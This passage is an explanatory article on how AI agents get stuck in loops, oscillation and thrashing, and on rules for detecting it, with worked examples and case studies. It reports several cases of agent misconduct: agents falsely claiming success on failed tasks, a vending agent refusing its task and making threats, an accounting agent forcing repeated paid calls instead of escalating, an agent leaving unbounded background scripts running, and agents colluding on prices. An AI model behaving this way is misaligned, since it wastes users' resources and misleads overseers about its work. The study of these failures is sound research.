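# Detecting loops, oscillation and thrashing in AI agents

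## What does it mean for an AI agent to be stuck?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Agents write software, operate desktop programs and search the web, sometimes for hundreds of steps with nobody watching. Some get stuck, which means they keep acting without getting closer to completing the task, even though each action may look sensible on its own. Loops, oscillation and thrashing are three ways of being stuck. Detecting them means recognizing from the record of a run, preferably while it is still going, that the agent has stopped making progress.

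### How an agent runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model puts the user's request into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The model can respond with a message to the user or with a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. The program executes the call, appends the result (the observation) to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, which ends the run. The run's trajectory is the ordered record of its actions and observations.

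Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build agents on the Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the code and the test file, edits the code, and runs the tests again. All three pass, the model writes a closing message, and the run ends. The agent uses the same test command twice, and the repeat is useful because it checks whether the edit worked.

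On every pass, the model receives the whole conversation so far, including all earlier tool calls and results, as GitHub's *The agent loop* explains for the company's own command-line agent. The prompt therefore keeps growing towards the limit of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When the history gets close to that limit, the program shortens or summarises it, a process called context compression or, more usually among developers, compaction. The model no longer receives anything the summary leaves out, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out. If the summary omits the contents of a file the agent has read, the agent has to read the file again, even though it may still be on the disk.

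Developers call the whole cycle "the agent loop", even when the agent is working properly. Below, "loop" means only the failure.

### Why nothing guarantees progress

An ordinary programming loop often has a built-in stopping point, such as the last of forty files. An agent's loop ends when the model's output contains no tool call, but in a stuck run that output is what has gone wrong. The basic design doesn't compare the state of the task with its state ten steps earlier, or check that the next call differs from the last one.

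Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops with no effective limit and confirmed 68 cases in 47 projects. One is in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a template. Its code calls the model and checks whether the reply contains a tool call or usable text. If the reply is empty, the code adds an instruction to respond with a real output and calls the model again. The code doesn't limit the number of retries or the total time, so if the model kept returning empty replies, the assistant would keep calling it indefinitely, with a longer prompt each time.

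The usual safeguard is a step cap, a fixed limit on the number of actions in a run. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) lists four ways for a run of the open-source agent OpenDev to end: the model replies with text alone, the model calls a special completion tool, the program uses up its allowance of recovery messages after errors, or the run reaches the step cap. Only the cap is guaranteed to end the run whatever the model outputs. But it doesn't ensure progress, and developers have to choose the number without knowing how many steps a task needs. In Anthropic's test-fixing example, a cap of two turns would have ended the run before the edit. Anthropic's toolkit sets no limit on turns or spending by default.

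An agent's claim that it has finished is also weak evidence. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop-computer tasks. The agent failed 71 of them, but ended 64 of those by claiming success. In one failed browser task, the model wrote mid-run, "Wait, I've been going in circles", and later declared the task done.

A stuck agent wastes money and time. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied a small open model's runs on CodeGym, a set of tasks that agents solve through long series of tool calls. They found that runs with a loop took on average 10.5 more actions and 11,000 more tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) than runs without one. If the repeated action has an effect outside the run, such as writing to a database or opening a support ticket, that effect is repeated too.

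### Loops, oscillation and thrashing

A loop is a stretch of a run in which the agent repeats earlier actions without learning or changing anything new. The simplest case is an agent that tries to read a file that does not exist, gets an error, and tries again. Bui added a loop detector to OpenDev after seeing agents do this. Loops can also occur without errors. One agent that Chen and colleagues examined had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool to find the next unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. It ran the search three times without marking anything, and each search succeeded and returned the same coordinates.

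Oscillation is switching back and forth between two or more actions or plans, each abandoning or undoing the last. In a failed run in an image editor, reported by Kumar and colleagues, the model wrote that the problem might be that it was repeatedly toggling the same checkboxes. Coding agents can oscillate too, and *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) counts the pieces of code that an agent deletes and later restores. Unlike in a loop, every step of an oscillation changes something, so a check for "nothing has changed since the last action" won't catch it. The lack of progress shows only over a longer stretch, when the work returns to an earlier state. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), which grades coding agents' process as well as their output, also separates the two, scoring duplicated steps and A-B-A-B patterns as different defects.

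An agent is thrashing when it spends most of its effort recovering information or state that it had and then lost. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an error message for one common case. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting* page, the program compresses a full context, but a very large file or tool output immediately fills it again. After this happens several times in a row, Claude Code stops retrying and reports that compression is thrashing.

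Milder forms are probably more common. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) found 61 cases of a coding agent rereading something within a session across nine runs, 24 of them involving content it had read before a context compression. The worst run used about 31,600 tokens refetching old material. This probably doesn't count as thrashing if the term requires *most* of the agent's effort to be wasted, because rereading made up 10.9% of all exploration calls, and 29.1% in the worst run. Four of the nine runs had no rereads, although every run went through at least one compression.

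One pattern can lead to another. Lost context can cause a loop, because an agent that loses the record of an action may take the action again. Chen and colleagues found that the share of CodeGym runs with at least one loop rose from 29.0% to 57.3% when the program summarised the agent's history instead of keeping all of it. A loop can also cause lost context, because each round adds text to the prompt. Hou and colleagues judged that 19 of their 68 unbounded cycles could fill the context window, which in many agents would trigger compression and remove more of the record. A loop can become an oscillation if the agent gives up a failing plan for a second one, which also fails, and then tries the first again.

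### Two neighbouring problems

A language model can get caught repeating the same words or sentence within a single response. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that developers have fixed this in many recent models, though it comes back in new forms in models that reason at length before answering. Anyone reading the response can see this kind of repetition. An agent's loop is a different fault, visible only in the trajectory, because each response can be short and well formed.

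Papers differ in what they call a loop, so their counts of "loops" do not always cover the same behaviour. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaviour in coding agents, uses "infinite loops" for repeated tool calls, failed attempts to repair errors the agent introduced, and endless edits to resolve merge conflicts. It also uses the term for long-winded reasoning that does not advance the task.

The other condition close to being stuck is steady progress toward the wrong goal. Kumar and colleagues describe a document-editing task in which the agent correctly carried out its plan, but the plan relied on mistaken assumptions about style and called for deletions that the grader penalised. The run would have scored 0.29 out of 1. With the right content in the plan, the same agent scored 0.99, and nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes a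 slower version, goal drift, in which an agent spends hundreds of edits making the current piece of code compile and the next test pass while gradually losing track of the original specification. A detector for stuck agents won't catch such runs because the agent is still making progress, so somebody has to check by other means whether it is pursuing the right goal.

### Useful repetition

Repetition is the obvious sign of a loop and takes little computation to detect, but healthy agents also repeat themselves often. An agent that has started a long job on a server checks every minute whether it has finished. An agent whose connection fails tries again, since many such failures clear up in seconds. A coding agent reruns the tests after each edit.

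Checking the results as well as the calls helps in some of these cases. Chen and colleagues count a repeated call as part of a loop only if it returns the same observation as before, so rerunning tests that now pass does not count. The detector in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a study of the programs that run coding agents, likewise looks for a repeated command together with a repeated failure. But the agent waiting for its server gets "still running" twenty times before it gets "finished", so its calls and their results both repeat even though it is right to wait. A second failed attempt to connect also looks the same as the start of a loop.

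An agent that reruns tests without changing its code may have a good reason. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) examined agents that did this. Some had received truncated or ambiguous output, or had started the tests incorrectly. One of them found the right command on a later try, and all 31 tests passed. Other agents already had a clear result and reran the tests anyway. To tell these cases apart, a detector has to judge whether the earlier output was usable, which it can't do from a count of repeats alone.

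Some runs with repeated steps still succeed. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counted a step as repeated from the third time an agent took the same action in the same state, a fairly lenient rule. Across three sets of tasks, 159 of 334 runs contained such steps, and 24 of those 159 succeeded. The paper therefore treats repetition as a sign that an agent may need help, not as proof of failure. *ProcCtrlBench* similarly treats weak progress as the problem, which duplicated steps alone do not establish.

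### Measuring a detector

A monitor (a program or model that watches a run and raises an alarm) will therefore sometimes flag a healthy run or miss a stuck one. Researchers describe these errors with three figures, which the following example illustrates using invented counts.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Healthy runs | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

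Precision is the share of flagged runs that are stuck, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Recall is the share of stuck runs that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that the monitor flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%.

More than half of the alarms in the table are wrong, even though the false-alarm rate is only 10%, because healthy runs outnumber stuck ones nine to one. If only 10 runs in 1,000 were stuck, the same monitor would flag 8 of them along with 99 healthy runs, and its precision would fall to about 7.5%. Precision therefore means little without the share of stuck runs in the sample. Lift accounts for this share by dividing a monitor's precision by the precision of flagging every run.

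Designers can usually catch more loops if they accept more false alarms. A rule that fires on the second identical call catches more loops than one that waits for the tenth, but it also flags more agents that are only waiting for a server. *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer's screen, starts with a sensitive rule designed for high recall, then has a language model check the screenshot and recent actions before treating the run as stuck.

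Published results are often incomplete. Of the 74 warnings that the code scanner of Hou and colleagues produced, 68 were right, a precision of 91.9%, but precision doesn't measure how many faulty projects the scanner missed. Kumar and colleagues instead report a recall of 42.3% and a false-alarm rate of 6.6% for their monitor, which looks for failing runs of every kind, stuck or not. Applied to their 71 failures and 290 successes, those rates would give about 30 right alarms and 19 wrong ones, a precision of roughly 61%.

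## What have stuck agents done in documented cases?

The server-counting run mentioned earlier comes first because it is short enough to follow call by call. The other runs cost more or lasted longer, and in some it is harder to say exactly what repeated.

### The server count

Chen and colleagues print part of this run in an appendix. The agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and had two tools. One found an unvisited server, starting from a given cell of the grid, and the other marked that server as visited.

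The agent searched from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned the server in that cell. The agent didn't mark the server as visited. It did other useful work, ran the same search again, got the same coordinates, and immediately ran the search a third time. The answer could not have changed, because the server would count as unvisited until the agent marked it.

Later in the run the agent marked the server, which ended the loop without anyone stepping in. The loop directly wasted two calls, fewer than the average of 6.5 repeated calls in this model's looping runs.

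Lost context might explain the second search, since the program was summarising the agent's history and other work had come in between, but it doesn't explain the third well. The program kept the six most recent messages intact whenever it summarised, so the second search and its result were almost certainly still in the prompt when the model searched a third time.

### The accounting agent

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, describes a much more expensive case. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for the trade press in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retells the incident step by step in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

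A global financial-services company deployed an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger, with permission to read and change internal billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a null marks a field as having no data) and called a formatting tool to handle the record, but the tool failed. The agent kept trying to force a correction instead of stopping or passing the record to a person. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

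That is more than four calls a second, at roughly $3 each. An agent that waits for each result before choosing its next action could hardly go that fast, so either many attempts ran at once or each attempt set off further calls. Churchill calls the loop "recursive", which fits the second explanation better.

It isn't clear how similar the calls were. Churchill writes that the agent tried to "brute-force" a fix, which could mean thousands of copies of one call or thousands of slightly different corrections. A rule that flags identical calls would catch the copies within seconds but might never catch the variations.

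The agent ran until somebody noticed, and a billing alert would probably not have helped. On Amazon's cloud, according to InfoQ (2026), a model call appears in the activity log within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data a day later. Churchill proposes a spending limit that the program checks before every paid call.

Mandiant doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the details. But the same weakness is easy to find in published code. Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 unbounded cycles and judged that 95.6% of them could run up the bill for model calls. About two thirds of the 68 were in projects built with LangGraph or AutoGen. Developers using these frameworks set up cycles through function calls, so the code may contain no visible loop. Many of these code faults may never have caused an incident.

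### Two agents replying to each other

*Agents of Chaos* describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents that had email, file storage and a shared chat server. Two of the agents, Ash and Flux, seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. It was a false alarm, because a user had been stepping in every few messages to get them to write more.

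The researchers then tried to cause a real loop. They asked Ash to check its files for recent changes and to keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash checked at longer and longer intervals for about three minutes, reported that the files were stable, and stopped.

The researchers then asked Ash to check a file for changes and write the time of each check into that same file, so every check would produce a new change. Ash wrote two background scripts with no stopping condition, one to update the file and one to watch it, and announced that the setup was complete.

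A third attempt, in which Ash and Flux were supposed to compare notes on their projects, caused confusion but no lasting loop. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for messages from a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the copy's. After about six minutes, it realized its mistake and ended the conversation.

An attempt finally worked when both agents were simply instructed to answer every message from the other with a comment and a new question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

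It is debatable whether the two agents were stuck. They designed a protocol for coordinating their work and wrote it up as a reusable skill, although nobody had asked for one. They were also following an instruction that had no end point. *Agents of Chaos* treats the exchange as a waste of the owner's resources, which seems fair, but a detector that looks for repeated actions would have found little, because the agents didn't keep sending the same messages.

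A spending limit might not have caught the nine-day conversation either. It used about as many tokens as the Qwen agent studied by Chen and colleagues used on two or three puzzles, at about 24,000 tokens each.

The background scripts are a different problem because the repetition moved outside the agent's trajectory. The trajectory shows a short task that appeared to succeed, while the scripts kept running on the owner's server. During the long conversation, Flux also set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. When the user asked what would happen with ten monitored files, Ash correctly warned of wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later. It then left the existing scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

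Someone other than the agents' owner started the nine-day conversation. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) reports research in which outsiders also drew agents into long, costly chains of tool calls, while the agents still completed the user's task.

### Running a vending machine

Some of the most detailed records of stuck agents come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave each agent a simulated business with $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent ordered stock by email and sent a second agent to fill the machine. If the model replied without a tool call, the program prompted it to continue its mission by using its tools. A run could last 2,000 messages. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far more capable.

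Most of the breakdowns began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date in the supplier's confirmation email. The goods often arrived later that day, so the agent's attempt to stock the machine failed. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours and checking again.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, and wrongly concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier every day to threaten legal action, cutting the notice it gave from 30 days to one second. Meanwhile, a daily fee used up the agent's money.

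In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also misread the rule for when the business would fail. It declared the business closed, although the simulation had no option to close it, and when the $2 fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. In a later message, it claimed that $24 had been stolen. The program kept prompting the model to continue, and the model refused. The run ended with an empty reply nearly 700 messages after the first refusal.

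In its worst run, o3-mini, an OpenAI model, mistook an order in transit for a delivered one. It then began to write that it was moving to the next day without making the tool call that would do so. The program sent its reminder, and the model wrote almost the same sentence again. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the run reached its limit.

Comparing tool calls would not have caught Sonnet, which was refusing to act, or o3-mini, which was only describing its actions. It would probably have missed Haiku too, because the emails changed from day to day. Checking sales would have done better, because the machine was selling nothing in all three runs.

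*Beyond pass@1* (2026) calls this kind of change, from coherent but mistaken work to incoherent looping, a "meltdown". A full memory can't be the whole explanation. Backlund and Petersson gave each agent only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, and across nine models they found almost no correlation (0.167) between the day that memory filled up and the day sales stopped. On average, Sonnet's runs stopped making sales 51 days after the memory filled up, and Haiku's stopped 24 days before.

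An agent can also recover from a meltdown on its own. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash announced at message 245 that its business had failed, and later offered to search the web for cat videos. More than 800 messages after giving up, it noticed that a delivery email had arrived after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It sent the second agent to try again and made some sales.

Newer models face a harder version of the test. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a full simulated year with dishonest suppliers and other disruptions. A conference slide published by AI Engineer (2026) lists a run at about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests on the slide. The problems that reporters pick out have also changed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.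 The problem it describes is that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. An average can hide a bad run, but this behavior is very different from the earlier case of an agent writing to the FBI about $24.

*AutoVend* (2026), a similar test with several machines and a warehouse, includes a mistake much like the old delivery one. An agent running on Kimi K3, a recent model, tried to restock seven sites while an order was still in transit, and the simulation rejected all 49 of its allocations. The agent then ended the day and waited for the delivery.

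Another Kimi K3 run shows that newer models can still repeat themselves wastefully. Between days 136 and 169, the agent placed the same order for 21 products six times. Some of the products needed restocking, but others had sold nothing in that period. The agent bought 80 more units of one of these unsold products when the warehouse already held 2,158 usable units. The paper presents both runs as illustrations and doesn't estimate how common such behaviour is.

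### Which pattern each case shows

Under the definitions used here, only the server count is definitely a loop. The table gives the most likely reading of each case and shows whether a simple detector that looks for the same call with the same result would catch it.

| Case | Pattern | Would a simple repeat detector catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Server count | Loop | Yes, at the second search |
| Accounting agent | Probably a loop | Only if the calls and errors were identical |
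| Ash and Flux's conversation | Endless exchange with changing content | Probably not |
| Ash's background scripts | Endless processes outside the trajectory | No |
| Haiku's threats | Loop with changing wording | Probably not |
| Sonnet's refusals | Abandoned task, then a loop without tool calls | No |
| o3-mini's unmade calls | Loop without tool calls | No |
| Kimi K3's orders | Partly useful repetition | Only if it ignored changes in stock |

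None of these agents clearly oscillated or thrashed. The image-editor run described earlier, in which a model kept toggling the same checkboxes, is a better example of oscillation. The server-counting agent may have lost the record of its first search, but it needed only two calls to recover what it had lost.

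## How can a loop be defined so that a program can recognise it?

To recognise a loop, a program needs a rule about things it can compare, such as the text of two tool calls. It can't directly apply the definition of a loop as repetition in which the agent learns and changes nothing new, because it has no test for "learning" or "new". Researchers have proposed several such rules, which pick out different steps of the same run as a loop.

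One definition applies to an agent's source code rather than to its runs. Hou and colleagues searched code for unbounded cycles by checking whether an effective limit covers the feedback path, the route by which one model output leads to the next model call. This check identifies programs that could run forever, but an agent with a working step cap passes even if it spends every permitted step repeating itself. The other definitions apply to a trajectory, so they can be compared on an example.

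### An example run

In this invented run, a coding agent is trying to fix a failing test. The file it is working on starts as version A.

| Step | Call | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read file | Contents of version A |
| 2 | Run test | Fails |
| 3 | Edit file to version B | File updated |
| 4 | Run test | Same failure |
| 5 | Revert file to version A | File updated |
| 6 | Run test | Same failure |
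| 7 | Edit file to version B | File updated |
| 8 | Run test | Same failure |
| 9 | Poll server job | Pending |
| 10 | Poll server job | Pending |
| 11 | Poll server job | Done |

The edits and the revert use the same tool with different arguments, and every failing test prints exactly the same text.

A good rule would flag only steps 6 to 8. In these steps the agent tests A again, restores B and tests B again, although both versions had already failed by the end of step 4. This is also an oscillation. Step 4 is useful because it is the first test of version B, and undoing a failed edit at step 5 is reasonable. In the last three steps the agent is only waiting for a job to finish.

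### Comparing only the calls

The simplest rules ignore what the tools return. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives one as a formula. The program computes a hash of each call, a short code that is always the same for identical text, and looks for two equal hashes close together:

$$\text{loop at step } t \iff \exists\, i < j \le t:\ \mathrm{hash}(a_i) = \mathrm{hash}(a_j)\ \text{and}\ j - i \le W$$

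$a_i$ is the call at step $i$, and $W$ is the window size. With a window of ten steps, the formula flags steps 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 11, each of which repeats an earlier call. With a window of three, it misses step 7 because the earlier edit to B was four steps back. The guide's description requires $k$ occurrences of a call before the program breaks the loop, but its formula requires only two.

Many developers would start with a stricter rule, such as the same call three times in a row. In the example, this rule fires only at step 11, when the third poll returns "done". It misses the whole back-and-forth between edits and tests, because the agent always makes an edit between test runs.

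A rule for alternating tools catches that part. One example is the A-B-A-B defect in *ProcCtrlBench*, which also covers repeated retries of one tool. Steps 2 to 8 fit the pattern if a program looks only at the tool names: test, edit, test, edit, test, edit, test. But a healthy agent that fixes seven different bugs and runs the tests after each fix also fits it. The program needs the arguments to tell whether an agent is writing new code or going back to old code.

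In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026), an agent had to open a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four movable joints, by choosing one joint at a time. The paper defines a loop as a sequence of three or more full actions that appears at least twice in the same trial. Repeated sequences can overlap, so a program first lists them all and then uses integer programming, a standard optimisation method, to choose the non-overlapping set that covers as much of the trial as possible.

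This definition works well on the example. The sequence "run test, edit to B, run test" appears at steps 2 to 4 and again at steps 6 to 8. The second appearance is what a good rule should flag, although the program can't recognise it until step 8 is complete. Three polls are too few to count as a repeated sequence, but six would be enough.

On the lockbox, the same rule gives weak evidence that an agent is stuck. Four joints allow only 64 possible sequences of three actions, and a trial can last 20 steps. An agent that chose joints at random for the full 20 steps would repeat some sequence of three more often than not. A coding agent, by contrast, has so many possible calls that it is unlikely to repeat an exact sequence of three by chance.

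### Comparing calls and observations

Chen and colleagues add the result of the call. They write the signature of step $t$ as

$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t),\ o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation and $\kappa$ is a function that removes differences in whitespace and argument order from the call. Step $t$ is a looping action if $x_t = x_i$ for some earlier step $i$. The earlier step can be any distance back. The observation must match byte for byte.

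In the example, this rule correctly flags the three bad steps (6, 7 and 8) and ignores step 11, where the same poll returned something new. It also wrongly flags step 10, the second poll, and step 4, the first test of version B. The failure message at step 4 was old, but the agent had not yet seen version B produce it. The rule misses this because neither the call nor the observation mentions the version.

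Chen and colleagues label a run as looping if it contains a single looping action, so a run with one unnecessary poll counts the same as a run with hundreds of repeated searches. They also compare each call with the complete log, including steps that the program has replaced with a summary in the agent's prompt. When they count only repeats of calls that the agent could still see word for word, the share of looping runs for their small Qwen model under compression drops from 57.3% to 25.2%. The larger figure includes agents that redid work because they had lost the record of it.

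### When the text changes slightly

Exact matching can miss repeated steps when their outputs differ only in unimportant details. Many test programs print how long the tests took. If step 4 ended with "1 failed in 0.41s" and step 6 with "1 failed in 0.43s", the observations would no longer match, and Chen and colleagues' rule would flag only steps 7 and 10. A timestamp or a random request number has the same effect. The developer can strip out details like these before comparing, but has to know which details are unimportant. Deleting every number would remove the timings but also hide progress from "3 failed" to "2 failed".

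Exact matching can also miss loops in text that a model generates. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a model that kept writing the same phrase in a numbered list. A detector that required the exact same sequence of tokens to repeat missed the loop, because the line number changed each time and the last word switched between "Minor" and "Major". A second detector, which looked for the repeated phrase inside the lines, caught it.

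Agents also reword their calls. An agent searching the web can ask the same question in ten ways, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's daily threats to its supplier in *Vending-Bench* were never quite the same email. *AgentLoop* (2026) therefore measures how similar two successive rounds of calls are. Its program groups the calls by tool, sorts their arguments and computes a score from the wording and from the overlap between the two sets of words. The overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of words that the texts share divided by the number of different words in both:

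$$J(X, Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}$$

It computes a similar score for the results. Word overlap tolerates small edits but is a poor guide to meaning. "Cheap flights to Paris" and "low-cost airfare to Paris" share two of six words and score 0.33. "Flights to Paris" and "flights to Rome" share two of four and score 0.5, although only the second pair contains a new question. Comparing adjacent rounds also means that step 6 of the example is never compared with step 2.

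*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) looks for longer patterns with two existing techniques. Sequitur compresses a sequence by replacing each repeated part with a symbol, which reveals the repeats. Matrix Profile, developed for measurements over time, finds stretches that closely resemble each other, so it can flag similar investigating or editing even when no two actions are identical. The program warns the agent that such a pattern "may" indicate a lack of progress. The caution is appropriate because most work on a large codebase consists of similar stretches of investigating and editing.

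Chen and colleagues have some evidence that looser matching is worse. In the same runs, they counted near-duplicates, which are calls to the same tool with different arguments, where either the arguments differed only slightly or the observation returned was identical. With the full history available, near-duplicates were more common in runs that solved the task than in runs that failed, while exact repeats were more common in failures. This may depend on the tasks. In a grid puzzle, changing row 3 to row 4 is a small edit that produces a different query. For an agent that rewords web searches, near-duplicates could be much better evidence of a loop.

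### Comparing states

A rule that took into account which version of the file each test ran on would distinguish step 4 from step 2. This requires a record of the state, the condition of whatever the agent is working on. *TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents' behaviour, treats a run as a path through such states, where $s_i$ is the state before action $a_i$. A cycle $l_{ij}$ is a stretch of the path that starts in state $s_i$ and returns to it, so that $s_j = s_i$, without visiting any state twice on the way. A single action that changes nothing is also a cycle.

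One cycle isn't yet a loop, because an agent may go back to an earlier state in order to try something else. *TIDE* counts a cycle as a loop only if the agent has just completed an identical one, with the same states and the same actions. The loop ratio is then

$$LR = \frac{\sum_{l_{ij} \in \text{loops}} (j - i)}{\text{total actions}}$$

The paper prints an algorithm for calculating it. For each run, the program adds the number of steps to a grand total and starts with an empty table of visited states, no previous cycle, and an end marker $t_{end}$ set to −1. It then goes through the run, and at each time $t$ it does the following:

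1. Compute a hash of the current state and look it up in the table.
2. If the state is new, store $t$ as the time of its latest visit and go on to the next state.
3. If the table already holds the state, with latest visit $i$, take the stretch from $i$ to $t$ as the current cycle.
4. If the stretch contains a smaller cycle, skip to item 7.
5. If the stretch begins where the previous cycle ended ($i = t_{end}$) and is identical to it, add its length, $t - i$, to the count of looping steps.
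6. Save the stretch as the previous cycle and set $t_{end}$ to $t$.
7. Store $t$ as the latest visit to this state.

After the last run, the program divides the looping steps by the grand total.

As printed, the algorithm can't count a loop that alternates between two states. Suppose the states are A, B, A, B, A at times 0 to 4. At time 2 the agent is back in A, so the program saves the cycle from 0 to 2 and sets $t_{end}$ to 2. At time 3 the agent is back in B. The program doesn't count the cycle from 1 to 3 because it doesn't begin at 2, but item 6 still moves $t_{end}$ to 3. At time 4 the agent completes a cycle from 2 to 4 that is identical to the first, but the program doesn't count it because $t_{end}$ is now 3. The same thing happens with every cycle of two or more steps, so the algorithm can count only single actions that leave the state unchanged.

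The formula, read literally, overcounts instead. In a long alternation between A and B, it counts the cycle from A to A and the overlapping cycle from B to B separately, so the ratio approaches 2. The algorithm would count each repetition once if it ignored any cycle that begins before the last saved one ended. The software that produced the paper's results may already do something like this.

If the state in the example is only the version of the file, then only steps 10 and 11 count, and the loop ratio is 2/11, or 18%. The agent also goes from A to B and back to A, but it runs a test while in B. Because the test leaves the file unchanged, it forms a smaller cycle inside the larger one, so the definition excludes the larger one.

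*Stop Going in Circles* doesn't require the repeats to be consecutive. Before the agent acts, the program builds a key $k_t$ from observable facts about the current state and looks up $N_t(k_t, a)$, the number of times that the agent has already taken the proposed action $a$ under that key. It treats the agent as stuck if

$$N_t(k_t, a) \ge 2$$

so it intercepts the third attempt. In one household simulation, the agent had put an uncooled tomato in a microwave and kept examining, opening and closing it. The rule stopped the third attempt to examine the closed microwave, even though other actions had come between the attempts.

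With the file version as the key, this rule fires once on the example, at step 11, where it would block the poll that would have returned "done". Including the latest observation in the key, as the paper does for one set of tasks, would delay the alarm by one poll. The rule misses the edits only because the agent starts polling instead of reverting to version A and testing it again. The rule would have intercepted that test as the third in the same state.

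Both methods depend on what the designer includes in the state. *TIDE* compares text exactly in text-based tasks. For agents that operate a screen, it uses an image model to convert each screenshot into a list of numbers and treats two screens as the same state if their similarity reaches 0.999. Without some tolerance, a clock in the corner would make every screen count as new, but a tolerance loose enough to allow for the clock may also hide a newly ticked checkbox.

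### Why a repeated state is not proof

Computer science has a classical version of this problem, called cycle finding. If each state of a process completely determines the next, a process that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same sequence forever. Floyd's algorithm, known as the tortoise and the hare, detects this while storing only two states. It runs one copy of the process at normal speed and another at double speed, and if there is a cycle, the two copies are eventually in the same state.

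The guarantee fails for an agent because the state of its task doesn't determine its next action. Most models choose their words partly at random. Zenkri and Brock ran ten trials per condition because they couldn't turn off this randomness in OpenAI's o1. The world can also change without the agent acting, as when the server job finishes between steps 10 and 11.

Even a model with no randomness can behave differently when it returns to the same situation, because its prompt is longer. A complete state would include that growing prompt, so unless compression happened to restore an earlier text, the state would never repeat and a strict cycle finder would find nothing. *Stop Going in Circles* leaves the history and the step number out of its key because they change even in a loop. This makes repeats detectable, but a repeated key is only evidence that the agent is stuck, because the agent may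 still break out by itself on the next step.

### Judging the meaning

The remaining option is to let a model read the steps. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, compare two neighbouring segments of $k$ steps each:

$$A_t = (n_{t-k}, \dots, n_{t-1}), \qquad B_t = (n_t, \dots, n_{t+k-1})$$

The run contains a loop if, for some $t$, a language model judges that $B_t$ repeats $A_t$ in meaning with no observable progress. The model's input is the purpose of each step, the action, a summary of the agent's reasoning and the outcome. It could recognise that steps 7 and 8 of the example repeat steps 5 and 6 in meaning (switch to the other version, test it, get the same failure), and that polling is a normal way to wait. It could also get either of these wrong, so the definition alone doesn't determine which steps it would flag.

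This check is slow. A run of 11 steps has 30 pairs of neighbouring segments of equal length, and a run of 100 steps has 2,500. Bi and colleagues found that looking for loops took about 85 seconds, longer than any of their other checks, because the number of model calls grows with the square of the number of candidate segments.

*Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 as a judge to score each turn from the second onward between 0 and 1, instead of giving a yes or no. A clearly different approach gets 0.2, a similar strategy with superficial changes gets 0.6, and a word-for-word copy of an earlier failed action gets 1. The scale suits reworded actions, but a monitor still needs a cutoff for raising the alarm. The paper also defines stagnation as repeating strategies that have failed. The server-counting agent's searches all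 succeeded, so a judge that applied the definition literally would not count them.

The table sets the rules side by side. The steps that a good rule should flag are 6, 7 and 8.

| Rule | What it compares | Steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same call within ten steps (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*) | Calls | 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 11 |
| Same call three times in a row | Calls | 11 |
| Alternating tools | Tool names | 2 to 8 |
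| Repeated sequence of three or more (Zenkri and Brock) | Calls | 2 to 4, 6 to 8 |
| Exact repeat (Chen and colleagues) | Calls and observations | 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 |
| Consecutive identical cycles (*TIDE*) | States and calls | 10, 11 |
| Third use of a call in the same state (*Stop Going in Circles*) | States and calls | 11 |
| Same meaning, no progress (Bi and colleagues) | Meaning | Depends on the judge |

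### Measuring progress

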